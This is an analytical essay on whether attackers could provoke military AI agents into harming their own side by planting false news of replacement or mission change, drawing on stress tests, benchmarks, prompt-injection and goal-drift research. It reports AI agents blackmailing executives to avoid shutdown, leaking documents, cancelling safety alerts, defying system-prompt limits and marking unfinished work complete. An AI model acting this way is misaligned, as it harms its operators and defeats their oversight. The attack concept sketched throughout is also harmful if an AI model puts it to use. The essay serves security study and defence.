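# Staged replacement or mission change as a way to provoke enemy AI agents into harmful acts

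## What the attack would be and which agents it could reach

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task over many steps, using tools such as email, code or control software. Companies use agents to write programs and answer customers. Armed forces have started using them to sift intelligence and plan to use them to attack computer networks. In stress tests that the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2025, some agents blackmailed staff or leaked documents after reading that they would be replaced or that their organisation's aims had changed. In a provocation attack, an attacker would put this behaviour to military use by planting false news of a replacement, a shutdown or a changed mission (a staged notice) where an enemy agent would read it. The agent, reasoning from that news, would then choose to harm its own side.

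It is far from clear that this attack would work. The threat may be real, but it may add little to ordinary deception, which Chinese military writers on countering AI already discuss. The behaviour may also be a product of laboratory conditions that will fade with better training. Each of these views depends on how an agent takes in news of its replacement or a changed mission.

### How news gets into an agent

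Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, divide an agent into four parts. A perception module gathers outside data, a cognitive module built around the language model sets goals and plans, an action module operates the tools, and a learning module adjusts later behaviour based on earlier results. The agent runs in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model text, and the model writes a next step, such as a search. The software then runs the search, adds the results to the text, and returns it to the model for the next step.

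The context is all the text the model has when it decides what to do next. It usually opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the agent. It then includes the day's orders, messages from people and other agents, documents the agent has looked up, and notes it saved in earlier sessions, which developers call its memory. A planning agent at a headquarters might work from two pages of system prompt and several hundred pages of reports, almost none of them written by its operator.

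Nothing inside the model keeps these kinds of text reliably apart. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Developers join their own instructions and outside material into a single prompt, then act as if there were a firm boundary between the two. But the model has no such boundary and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Database software had a similar weakness for years, until engineers made it treat certain fields as data, whatever was typed into them. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. Developers can label outside text as data, or train the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction elsewhere. These measures lower the risk, but David C argues that they may never remove it, because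 the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between instructions and data.

If an agent saves a staged notice in its long-term memory, the notice could shape a decision months later, long after anyone would think to look for it. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a 2026 paper on memory poisoning, examines a similar attack, in which outsiders who have no access to an agent and know only what is public try to get malicious or misleading content into its long-term memory, where it will influence later tasks.

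### Provocation and indirect prompt injection

The established way to attack an agent through what it reads is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in that material and the agent carries them out. The attacker doesn't have to deal with the agent directly. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an order to approve the application inside a CV, and the recruiter's model follows it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the failure as one of authority. A user sets a legitimate task, the agent consults an outside source to complete it, and text from that source steers the agent as though whoever wrote it had the right to give orders.

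Provocation would use the same entry points as injection. Suppose an army has an agent whose task is to keep a radar programme on schedule, with access to the programme's files and to outside email. An opponent could attack it by injection, hiding a command in a supplier's document that tells the agent to send a certain file to an outside address, which the agent then does. The opponent could instead provoke the agent by planting a report that headquarters intends to scrap the programme. The report contains no instructions, but the agent itself concludes that a leak might win outside support and save the programme, so it leaks the file. The army's loss may be identical in both cases, but the injected agent mistakes an enemy's order for a legitimate one, while the provoked agent knows who is in charge and acts against them anyway.

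Provocation also differs from ordinary deception, which leaves an agent mistaken but still loyal. For example, an opponent might plant a false report that a bridge is down, so that a logistics agent sends its lorries the long way round. *When Agents Remember Too Much* distinguishes planting misleading information, which leads an agent into incorrect outputs or unintended actions, from planting instructions that make it pass on a user's secrets. Provocation would use misleading information alone to get the agent to reveal those secrets.

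This attack falls between two problems that security specialists tend to treat separately, agentic misalignment and adversarial compromise. Agentic misalignment means harmful acts that an agent chooses by its own reasoning, against its operator's wishes and without being told to do them. Anthropic used much the same definition in July 2026, describing a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes misalignment from adversarial compromise partly because misalignment can arise in training without an adversary. In a provocation, the tendency to cause harm would arise in that way, and the adversary would create the situation that triggers it. *Agentic Insider Threat*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's vulnerability database, attributes the behaviour to an agent's circumstances and not to adversarial prompting.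 That describes the tests fairly, but outside a test an agent learns about its circumstances largely through text, which an opponent can forge.

Defenders cannot catch a staged notice with a filter that looks for commands in incoming documents, because the notice contains none. News that a programme will close is also normal for an agent to read, and it is sometimes true.

### Four conditions

For a provocation to succeed, four things have to happen in turn:

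1. The notice reaches the agent, which means that it enters the context at some point while the agent is working.
2. The agent believes the notice, in the limited sense that its later reasoning and actions take the news as true.
3. The agent responds with harm. It could also carry on as before, ask its operator, or hand over its work in good order.
4. The harm serves the attacker.

Since each step depends on the one before it, the chance of success is a product:

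P(success) = P(reach) × P(belief, given reach) × P(harm, given belief) × P(benefit, given harm)

If each of the four steps had an even chance of succeeding, a figure invented for illustration, the attack would work about one time in sixteen. An attacker can try more than once and against many agents. But copies of the same model with similar instructions will tend to react alike, so a hundred notices sent to a hundred copies would not amount to a hundred independent attempts. They might fail nearly everywhere or succeed nearly everywhere, and a military planner would worry about the second possibility.

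The fourth condition, that the harm must benefit the attacker, is easy to overlook. An agent that blackmails its own colonel to stay in service harms its army, but the enemy may gain little from it. An attacker who injects a command can specify the act, whereas one who stages a notice supplies only a motive and has to hope that the agent chooses a useful act.

### Where the idea comes from

The technology writer Ben Dickson appears to have been the first to describe this attack clearly, in a paragraph of his June 2025 TechTalks article *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*. Dickson was reporting on the stress tests and saw in them a hint of a new kind of attack. A malicious actor could manufacture a threat to an agent that holds privileged access. The agent would respond by misusing that access, damaging a system that the attacker had no way into.

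Dickson wrote about companies, offered no experiment, and applied the idea only to threats against the agent itself, though the same article lists a change in the organisation's direction as the other trigger. Dickson also refers to a "panic response", which is hard to reconcile with the article's own account of models that reasoned their way to harm, often acknowledging that they were breaking ethical rules. The difference matters to an attacker because panic would be hard to direct, whereas an agent that calculates might be predictable to someone who knows its goals.

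Later writers have come close to the idea without describing it as an attack. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a second-hand summary, the CNAS report warns that the "friction and deception" of conflict may trigger misalignment that standard evaluations miss. In that summary, deception is a general condition of war that nobody aims at an agent's loyalty. An essay on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, considers the explanation that models resist shutdown because they have absorbed a script from fiction in which machines do so. If that is right, the essay argues, the problem is more serious, because it raises the question of what other narratives models have absorbed. An opponent looking for ways to provoke an agent would ask the same question. The military version of provocation is still an extrapolation from one paragraph of journalism and a body of laboratory tests.

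### Military agents in use and in preparation

How much the extrapolation matters depends on which agents armed forces run. The United States has published the most about its plans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Enterprise Agents, is for office work. A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial models. According to Fudan University, more than 1.3 million of them had used it within five months of its launch and had deployed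 hundreds of thousands of agents.

Hegseth instructed the department to have the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Military agents will therefore run on models closely related to those that researchers stress-test, and an opponent can rehearse a provocation on the public version, although military copies may have different instructions or extra training. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its operators want, and a provocation would work only where that match is imperfect.

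Agent Network went from plan to launch in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They do not select or strike targets on their own. That limits what a provoked agent could do, but it could still omit or slant an option it prepares for a commander. What the agents read is also a worry, because intelligence services deliberately collect the enemy's words. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an intelligence security official from outside the programme who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all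 of them will be nearly impossible.

The most exposed agent on public record is one that the US Army has yet to field, under a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive network operations, is developing it. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported from documents for potential contractors that the programme is mainly for offensive missions. Its agents would find their own way through computer networks and "neutralize" targets, which can mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. According to public records cited in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool must work with "minimal human oversight", including on networks with no outside connection. In one example from the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds the other devices on the network and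 makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The Army chose one bid out of 65 white papers on 8 October. The slides plan a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work, but the contract had still not been awarded in late October, so that date has probably slipped.

If ECHOTRIBBLE runs on a language model, almost everything that enters its context during a mission will come from enemy machines. On a disconnected network, it could not ask its operators whether a piece of news was true. It would also carry destructive tools. However, news about its own future may matter little to an agent on a short mission to disable one server, and a defender who spots the agent can delete it instead. The Army is aware of the general danger. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, an official said that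 vulnerable agents "roaming around" would leave the service exposed if adversaries attacked them.

Much less is public about other countries. Rickli and Knappe report that China's armed forces are exploring teams of cooperating agents, but say it is unclear how far Russia, Ukraine or Israel have gone. They consider many military uses of agents still experimental. An attacker could therefore read a fair amount about an American agent before trying to provoke it, while an American planner targeting another country's agent would have much less information.

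### Whether it has happened

No case of provocation appears to be publicly known. In the best-known story of a military AI attacking its own side, reported in 2023, a US Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation to protect its mission. Rickli and Knappe note that the episode turned out to be a thought experiment.

The real incidents of 2026 had causes other than staged replacement or mission change. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Just Security, a site on security law and policy, counts such break-ins as real-world evidence of misalignment. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk analysed about 1,300 transcripts for a report that the independent evaluator METR published in August. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they found that the agents had been scouting out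 a grading check that OpenAI never ran. A false belief about their situation may therefore have helped drive the agents to harm, but that belief concerned how they would be scored, and there is no sign that an opponent planted it.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Few military agents have been in service for long, and neither attacker nor victim would have much reason to publicize an attack. The victim might not know it had been attacked. CNAS points out that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. Investigators who traced a leak to the agent's own reasoning could easily stop there, without checking who wrote the news that prompted it.

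## The view that an agent's own reactions can be turned against its side

The argument for taking provocation seriously is that if an event reliably changes how an agent behaves, and the agent learns of such events only by reading about them, then anyone who can fake a report of the event can cause the behaviour.

How reliable the reaction has to be depends on the attacker's goal. Getting one agent to leak one file this week requires a strong and predictable reaction, but a much weaker one could be enough to make an army stop trusting its own agents.

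### Why a filter would miss it

Attacks on commercial agents have moved some way in this direction. Early prompt injections were blunt orders hidden in web pages, and newer models are better at ignoring them. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist invents a situation that makes the victim's cooperation seem reasonable. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email about a company restructuring that was meant to make ChatGPT send out an employee's details. It worked in half of the tests.

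A common recommendation is to filter outside text before it reaches the agent, separating attacks from ordinary material. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The restructuring email at least contained instructions, disguised as routine business. Catching a staged notice would require knowing whether headquarters really meant to close the programme.

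Part of OpenAI's account counts against the view. Most of the attacks the company sees are attempts to get secrets out of ChatGPT, and most of those it knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. An agent that won't give secrets to outsiders might also reject its own idea of leaking them. But developers train that refusal on outsiders' requests, so it may not carry over to a plan the agent reached through its own reasoning.

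In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI co-workers would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that agencies should treat AI agents much as counterintelligence officers treat trusted staff, who have legitimate access and whose minds nobody can fully inspect. Graves is mainly concerned with agents that go wrong without an enemy's help, for example by leaving the wrong reports out of a summary. But the essay also notes that the models in Anthropic's 2025 tests all had access, a goal, pressure and a route to act. An agency supplies the access, goal and route when it puts an agent to work, so an outsider would need to add only the pressure.

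### The June 2025 stress tests

Anthropic's tests are still the best-known evidence that news can turn an agent against its own side. The researchers had 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers each work as an email agent at a fictional company. The model typically had a harmless goal in its system prompt, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness (Salib, 2025, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*). It also had the company's email archive and tools for sending messages and carrying out digital commands.

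In the blackmail test, the archive showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In another test, the model faced no threat, but the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. An apparent competitor then wrote to ask for confidential plans. The researchers made clear to the model that it would not lose its place for refusing and would gain nothing by agreeing. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time. Salib reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%.

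The researchers also built a deliberately extreme case in which Kyle was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

Replacement and a changed mission each seem to have been enough to provoke harm on their own. Rates of harm stayed high in the leak test, which involved no threat to the model, and in some versions of the replacement tests where the model had no assigned goal and read that its successor would fully share its aims. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the models did no harm except in one run out of a hundred, in which Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information. The inference depends on this contrast, which ties the harm to the news rather than to a general readiness to misbehave.

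The news was also false, as the researchers had invented Kyle, the affair and the successor. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from a Washington think tank, explains that researchers deliberately introduce threats of shutdown in such experiments, and it warns readers not to mistake the results for ordinary behaviour. The staging makes the experiments relevant to provocation, because the models acted on fictional emails that the researchers had put where they would read them. An opponent's staged notice would differ mainly in its purpose and in how much of the agent's surroundings the opponent controlled.

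The models also did not believe everything they read. In one run that Salib quotes, Claude Opus 4 noted Kyle's assurance that the new system would keep the same priorities, objected that nobody could verify this, and concluded that it had to preserve itself. It doubted the reassurance but accepted the threat. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and one run proves little. Still, suspicion does not necessarily make an agent safe, because the agent may suspect its own side.

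The usual objection to these tests, that they were contrived, is a good reason to expect few accidents but a much weaker reason to dismiss an attack. An attacker can deliberately combine cues that would almost never occur together by chance. Anthropic itself has said that the tests were contrived. In the passages that Nolan quotes, its researchers explain that they forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer gentler alternatives. They also acknowledge, as CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports, that a model at work is unlikely to meet so many of these cues at once.

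But an enemy would have less control than Anthropic's researchers, who wrote the system prompt and every email in the archive. An enemy would add a few documents to a mass of genuine ones and might not know the agent's goal. The researchers could also rule out milder options. Some versions of the archive included emails in which colleagues tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and Salib accepts that without them many models would have tried persuasion before blackmail. An agent that responded to a staged notice only by protesting would not help the enemy.

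The leak test is the closest to what a military attacker would want, but it was also the least like a pure provocation, because the competitor asked for the plans by email and so gave the model a recipient. A filter that looks for requests could have caught that email. Without a request, the agent has to think of leaking by itself and decide where to send the file.

### How much the news adds

An agent that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance doesn't need provoking, so the attacker contributes only the extra harm that the news causes. The 2025 tests measured this extra harm only for models that are now old. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate it for ten newer ones. It uses 35 office scenarios covering seven industries and five kinds of threat. In each, the agent comes across a threat to itself, its goals or its resources while doing routine tasks. It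 also finds an opening for misconduct, such as a calendar entry that it can edit without anyone's approval. The researchers then removed the threat, the opening or both, and ran each model 25 times per scenario.

With neither present, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs. The table compares runs that had both with runs that had only the opening. The last column shows the difference, which is roughly how much a staged notice could increase misbehavior in an agent that already has the means to do harm.

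| Model | Threat and opening | Opening alone | Added by the threat (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | +27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | +19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 18.4% | +14.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 1.9% | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
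| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | −3.8 |

The threat made a large difference for three of the ten models. For the rest, it raised the rate of misbehavior by about five points or less, and the two smallest GPT-5.4 models misbehaved slightly more often without it. Zhang and colleagues hesitate to attribute this reversal to noise because the two models come from the same family. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in more than a third of runs, but it did so almost as often when it had read no bad news, so its high overall rate is weak evidence that an attacker could provoke it this way.

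These averages may understate the effect of replacement and a changed mission, because three of the five kinds of threat they cover concern upgrades, tools and data instead. Zhang and colleagues found that threats to the agent itself and to its goals tended to produce more misconduct than the rest, although they caution that they had too few scenarios to be sure. Much of the misconduct was milder than blackmail, such as slanting a report, lobbying an administrator for an extension or marking unfinished work as complete. A model that slants a sales comparison to avoid replacement might still refuse to help an enemy. But in one scenario close to the blackmail test, the agent found potentially compromising expenses in a manager's record and could use them to pressure the manager or obstruct a planned downgrade of its own model. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved at a high rate in that scenario.

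News of a replacement or mission change reliably changes how some models behave, but not others. The exceptions include Claude models whose later training, Anthropic says, almost eliminated blackmail. An attacker would therefore have to know which model an enemy agent runs on.

### Planted comments that made coding agents disobey

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goals or limits in its system prompt. They came closer to a real attacker's position by leaving the agent's instructions alone and changing only the material it worked on. They put the pressure to drift in code comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another. A computer ignores these comments when it runs the program, but a language model reads them along with everything else.

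The researchers tested three models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, inside an open-source coding agent called OpenCode. In each run the agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order. Its system prompt set a limit that favoured one value over another, and on each task the agent either kept to the limit or broke it. There were three pairings:

- **Utility and privacy.** The agent had to pass on user records either in full or with the personal details anonymised.
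- **Convenience and security.** It had to write test passwords into the code or keep them out.
- **Efficiency and security.** It had to rely on an earlier identity check to save time, or repeat the check before every sensitive payment operation.

Saebo and colleagues set the limit in each direction, with and without planted comments arguing against it. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly suggestion to news of a regulatory inquiry. They ran each of three models ten times in each of the twelve conditions, for a total of 360 runs. A program searched the resulting code for signs that the agent had broken its limit. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether the breaches looked deliberate.

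GPT-5 mini changed the most. When its system prompt required it to pass on full user records, it never broke the limit without planted comments and broke it almost every time with them. When it was instructed to skip the repeated identity check, it complied on the first task, then broke the limit more and more often, and by the ninth task broke it in every run. Gemini 3 Flash classified those breaches as deliberate. Haiku 4.5 rarely disobeyed without comments, but with them it drifted towards privacy in the first pairing and towards security in the second. In the payment pairing, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly changed, apart from one Grok run that broke the limit on every task.

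Some of the disobedience was unrelated to the comments. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the test passwords even when no comments argued against including them, and the judge found no sign of intent. The models may simply have failed to follow a fiddly instruction.

Comments that appealed to security or privacy often caused drift, while comments that argued against them mostly didn't. Saebo and colleagues take this as evidence that models hold some values more strongly than others, regardless of their current instructions. They point out that someone able to add to the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate orders, which is a small-scale version of how provocation works.

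Most of the drift, however, was towards security and privacy, so the result shows that planted circumstances can cause disobedience, but not that they cause harm. An agent that disobeys orders so that it can protect people's data is hardly a traitor, and a human engineer who read that regulators had objected might do the same, though an engineer would probably ask first. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. Under planted comments, it sent out personal data that its system prompt told it to anonymise, and its output openly stated that it was doing so. The researchers suspect that its safety training was weaker.

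Even well-meant disobedience could help an enemy. For example, a logistics agent with orders to share convoy schedules with an ally might stop after reading a forged report that the ally's network is compromised. The agent would be acting out of caution and nothing would have leaked, but the convoys would be late. A state that wanted to slow its opponent might prefer this to provoking the agent into blackmail, since it relies on behavior that the agent's training encourages.

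The experiment's results are hard to apply to staged notices for two reasons. The comments mixed news with instructions, and the more severe ones were outright orders, so the effect of the news alone is unknown. The codebases were also small, and the researchers admit that they made the limits somewhat artificial to force a yes-or-no choice.

Several of the same researchers found in another setting that pressure in the context is not enough to move every agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a fictional hedge fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, held to their orders apart from small fluctuations.

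The resistance was brittle. When the newer models took over a simulation that GPT-4o-mini had begun, with its record of drifting decisions in their context, many drifted in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently stayed on course across the trading experiments. The effect depends heavily on the task, since most models recovered well after a similar handover when they were ordering patients in an emergency room queue. This suggests that an attacker could succeed with a false record of what an agent has been doing where false news about its circumstances fails. But such a record is much harder to plant than a document, because it has to pass for the agent's own past work or a colleague's.

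One of these experiments tested a change of mission. After 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to give the model the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although the new order was genuine and came from the operator. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched. An agent that keeps pursuing its old goal after a real change of orders might also do so after a false one. The false notice would then have no effect, unless the agent also acted against whoever seemed to be changing the mission.

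### An agent that damaged its owner's email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest example outside a scripted test. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that ran continuously on their own machines, with email accounts, lasting memory and few restrictions. One researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails and ended up wiping its own local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The secret remained in the mailbox on the provider's website.

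In this case, an outsider gave an agent a reason that it treated as a duty, and the agent damaged its owner's property to fulfil that duty. Shapira and colleagues compare this with research finding that people do harm more easily when they have a moral justification. The case is weaker evidence for provocation because the outsider asked for the reset and approved it twice, so the agent was partly following instructions. The researchers also say that the episode does not establish a conflict of values. They were looking for single failures and did not measure how often such failures happen.

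### Why war might bring out more of this

None of this evidence comes from a military setting. CNAS gives the main argument for expecting worse there. The argument starts from the fact that a model can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing, because the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour in training. In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to run obstacle courses in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The fault became visible only when researchers moved the coin and the agent ignored it, running to the right-hand end anyway.

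War constantly changes conditions and produces situations that developers did not think to include in training. CNAS therefore suggests that hidden misalignment may surface more often in conflict, especially as adversaries try to disrupt AI systems. An adversary could deliberately look for situations in which a model's learned goal conflicts with its orders, much as the coin experiment created such a conflict by moving the coin.

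CNAS adds two reasons that apply to military agents in particular. First, stories of military AI turning on its operators are common, and models may have learned this behaviour from fiction too. A notice that resembled the start of such a story might therefore lead an agent to act as the AI in the story does. Second, developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require an agent to withhold information, deceive an enemy and support the use of force. Teaching an agent to do these things only when authorised is harder than teaching it never to do them. CNAS considers inappropriate whistleblowing one possible failure. An agent that read a convincing but false report of its own side's crimes might leak documents for reasons that its developers would normally applaud, much as the coding agents broke their orders to protect privacy.

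War is clearly unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary text and office tasks, but this doesn't mean the model will turn on its own side. The agent in the coin experiment did something useless but not treacherous, and a confused military agent might do the same. CNAS makes the claim cautiously, noting that there has been only limited research into whether military settings affect misalignment at all. It recommends that the government build realistic simulations of national security systems to find out.

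Armed forces also restrict their agents in ways that Anthropic's fictional company did not. CNAS notes that intelligence analysis agents generally see only some of the data, planning agents cannot carry out their own plans, and cyber agents run in isolated environments under human supervision. CNAS expects that armed forces will face pressure to relax these limits as agents improve, because an analysis agent is more useful when it can read more and a cyber agent is more useful with direct internet access.

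## The view that ordinary deception already does this better

An opponent who can put a staged notice in front of a military agent could instead use the same forged document to carry a hidden command or a false fact about the war. Either would give the opponent more control over what the agent does next. A sceptic can therefore accept all the stress tests' findings and still see little use for provocation.

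Suppose an AI agent keeps a radar programme on schedule. An opponent who mainly wants the radar to arrive late would only need to forge a test report showing a fault in a working part. The agent would do its job by ordering new tests, pushing back the next stage and explaining the delay to staff. The opponent wouldn't have to stage news of the programme's closure and hope for a useful leak.

The agent still has to read the false report and believe it, as it would a staged notice. After that, the deceiver's task is much easier, because the agent needs no motive to harm its own side. It causes harm by doing its job properly with false information that the deceiver chose for that purpose. Better alignment doesn't protect the victim, because even perfectly loyal agents, which couldn't be provoked, would still believe forged test reports.

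Armed forces already judge deception by how much control it gives them over the enemy's behaviour. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) sets out the American principles, which require a deception to produce a specific decision and not just a false belief. The decision must also come early enough for friendly forces to exploit it. NATO planners likewise start from what their commander wants the enemy to do. Someone who staged a notice of replacement or mission change could not promise a commander which act the agent would choose, or when.

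Provocation does better on another NATO principle, that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. Since Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service quickly, an American agent has good reason to expect to be replaced. But ordinary deception fits the principle just as well, since a headquarters agent reads about broken bridges and faulty parts every day.

American doctrine normally treats the enemy's intelligence systems as a channel to the commander, who is the target. An agent that sifts reports for a headquarters is one such channel, and a deceiver would want it to work properly. If it acted against the staff there, they would stop reading its reports, including the deceiver's false ones.

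### How China plans to deceive enemy AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, already trains its troops to fool enemy AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) opens with an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. One side, Blue, fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting showed as Red artillery. But Red had filled the range with decoy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue gave away its own positions by firing, and exercise control announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The deception worked because Blue's targeting system looked for targets as intended, so Red didn't need to turn the system against Blue.

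The PLA calls this "counter-AI warfare". According to Defense One, a May 2025 article in PLA Daily divided the subject into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argued for striking all three at once. Attacks on data feed enemy systems junk or corrupted examples. They also change how vehicles appear to radar, cameras and heat sensors, including by copying another vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to confuse a model or send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, so that computers waste capacity processing it.

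Neither the doctrine that Singer and Graham describe nor the American and NATO principles involve provoking an AI into disloyalty. Two Chinese ideas come close. The attacks on algorithms described in PLA Daily include breaking a model's "reward" signals, the scores that guide a learning system towards its goal. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when an attacker supplies a trigger. But breaking a system's reward signal disrupts its learning, and a backdoor makes it respond to whoever knows the trigger. Neither involves the system weighing its own future or mission and turning against its side. A People's Daily article of January 2026, summarised by Chinascope, is about electronic warfare and again describes decoys that make an opponent waste its fire.

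The omission is only weak evidence that provocation would fail. Most of the systems in these writings recognise images or signals, and a radar classifier can't process a message saying it will be replaced. Armed forces also keep some of their plans secret. Still, the published plans all rely on enemy systems processing false inputs as they normally would.

Chinese firms are also preparing for attacks on language models. Tencent Cloud offers tools that monitor a model's inputs and outputs to block injected commands, tainted data and leaks. Singer and Graham point out that companies market such products as defences, but that building them also improves the skills needed to attack an opponent's models.

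### Prompt injection as a military threat

In late 2025, current and former officers warned in Defense News that adversaries would probably use prompt injection to make chatbots steal files or otherwise act against their users. Liav Caspi, who served in the Israel Defense Forces' cyberwarfare unit and co-founded Legit Security, said that it was "like having a spy in your ranks". Caspi explained that an enemy could make an assistant delete records or bias decisions. Microsoft had reported the month before that adversaries were using such methods more.

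The assistant can do damage like a spy's, but it has no wish to betray anyone. As Caspi says, it isn't smart enough to notice the injection. An enemy can therefore get something like a spy's services without finding or creating any disloyalty. The enemy can also specify the file to copy or the record to delete, which raises the expected gain from the attack.

Since nobody can fully prevent injection, Caspi advises organisations to limit what an assistant can access. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data commercial models can access. Caspi likened an injected assistant inside such a system to an insider who cannot leave one room. Such limits would also contain a provoked agent, but they would do less against false facts, because an agent with restricted access can still give its users bad advice.

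### Planted logs that stopped attacking agents

Some of the best evidence that false information can mislead AI agents comes from defending computer networks against them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that sets out decoys for an attacking agent and misleads it in real time with injected commands. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) showed that defenders often don't need injected commands. They planted false logs, notices and files on a network before an attack, so that an agent reading them would give up, go astray or reveal itself. Of their 15 techniques, 11 depend on misinformation and only one requires an injected command.

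The researchers tested most of the techniques one at a time on three attacking agents, each run on four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Planted items succeeded in an average of about 55% to 68% of trials, depending on the model. But for false facts, success generally meant that the claim had entered the agent's running notes, so these rates may overstate how often an agent changed course.

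They also ran full attacks, in which an agent using GPT-4o tried to take over 11 practice machines, three times each with ten planted items in place and three times without. It never got into a machine that had the planted items. Without them, it got into seven of the machines at least once but never into the other four, so its failure on those four can't be credited to the planted items.

In one case, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted a message saying that nobody was allowed to test the machine. The agent concluded that it had no authority to continue and called off the attack. This was the closest these experiments came to a staged change of mission, and the agent didn't turn on whoever had sent it.

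Other planted items did more damage. All three agents ran unknown code on their own side's computers after reading something that made this look like a useful step in their task. Such code could give the defender a way into the attacker's systems. That is about as much as a military planner could want from a provoked agent, yet these agents were trying to do what their operators wanted.

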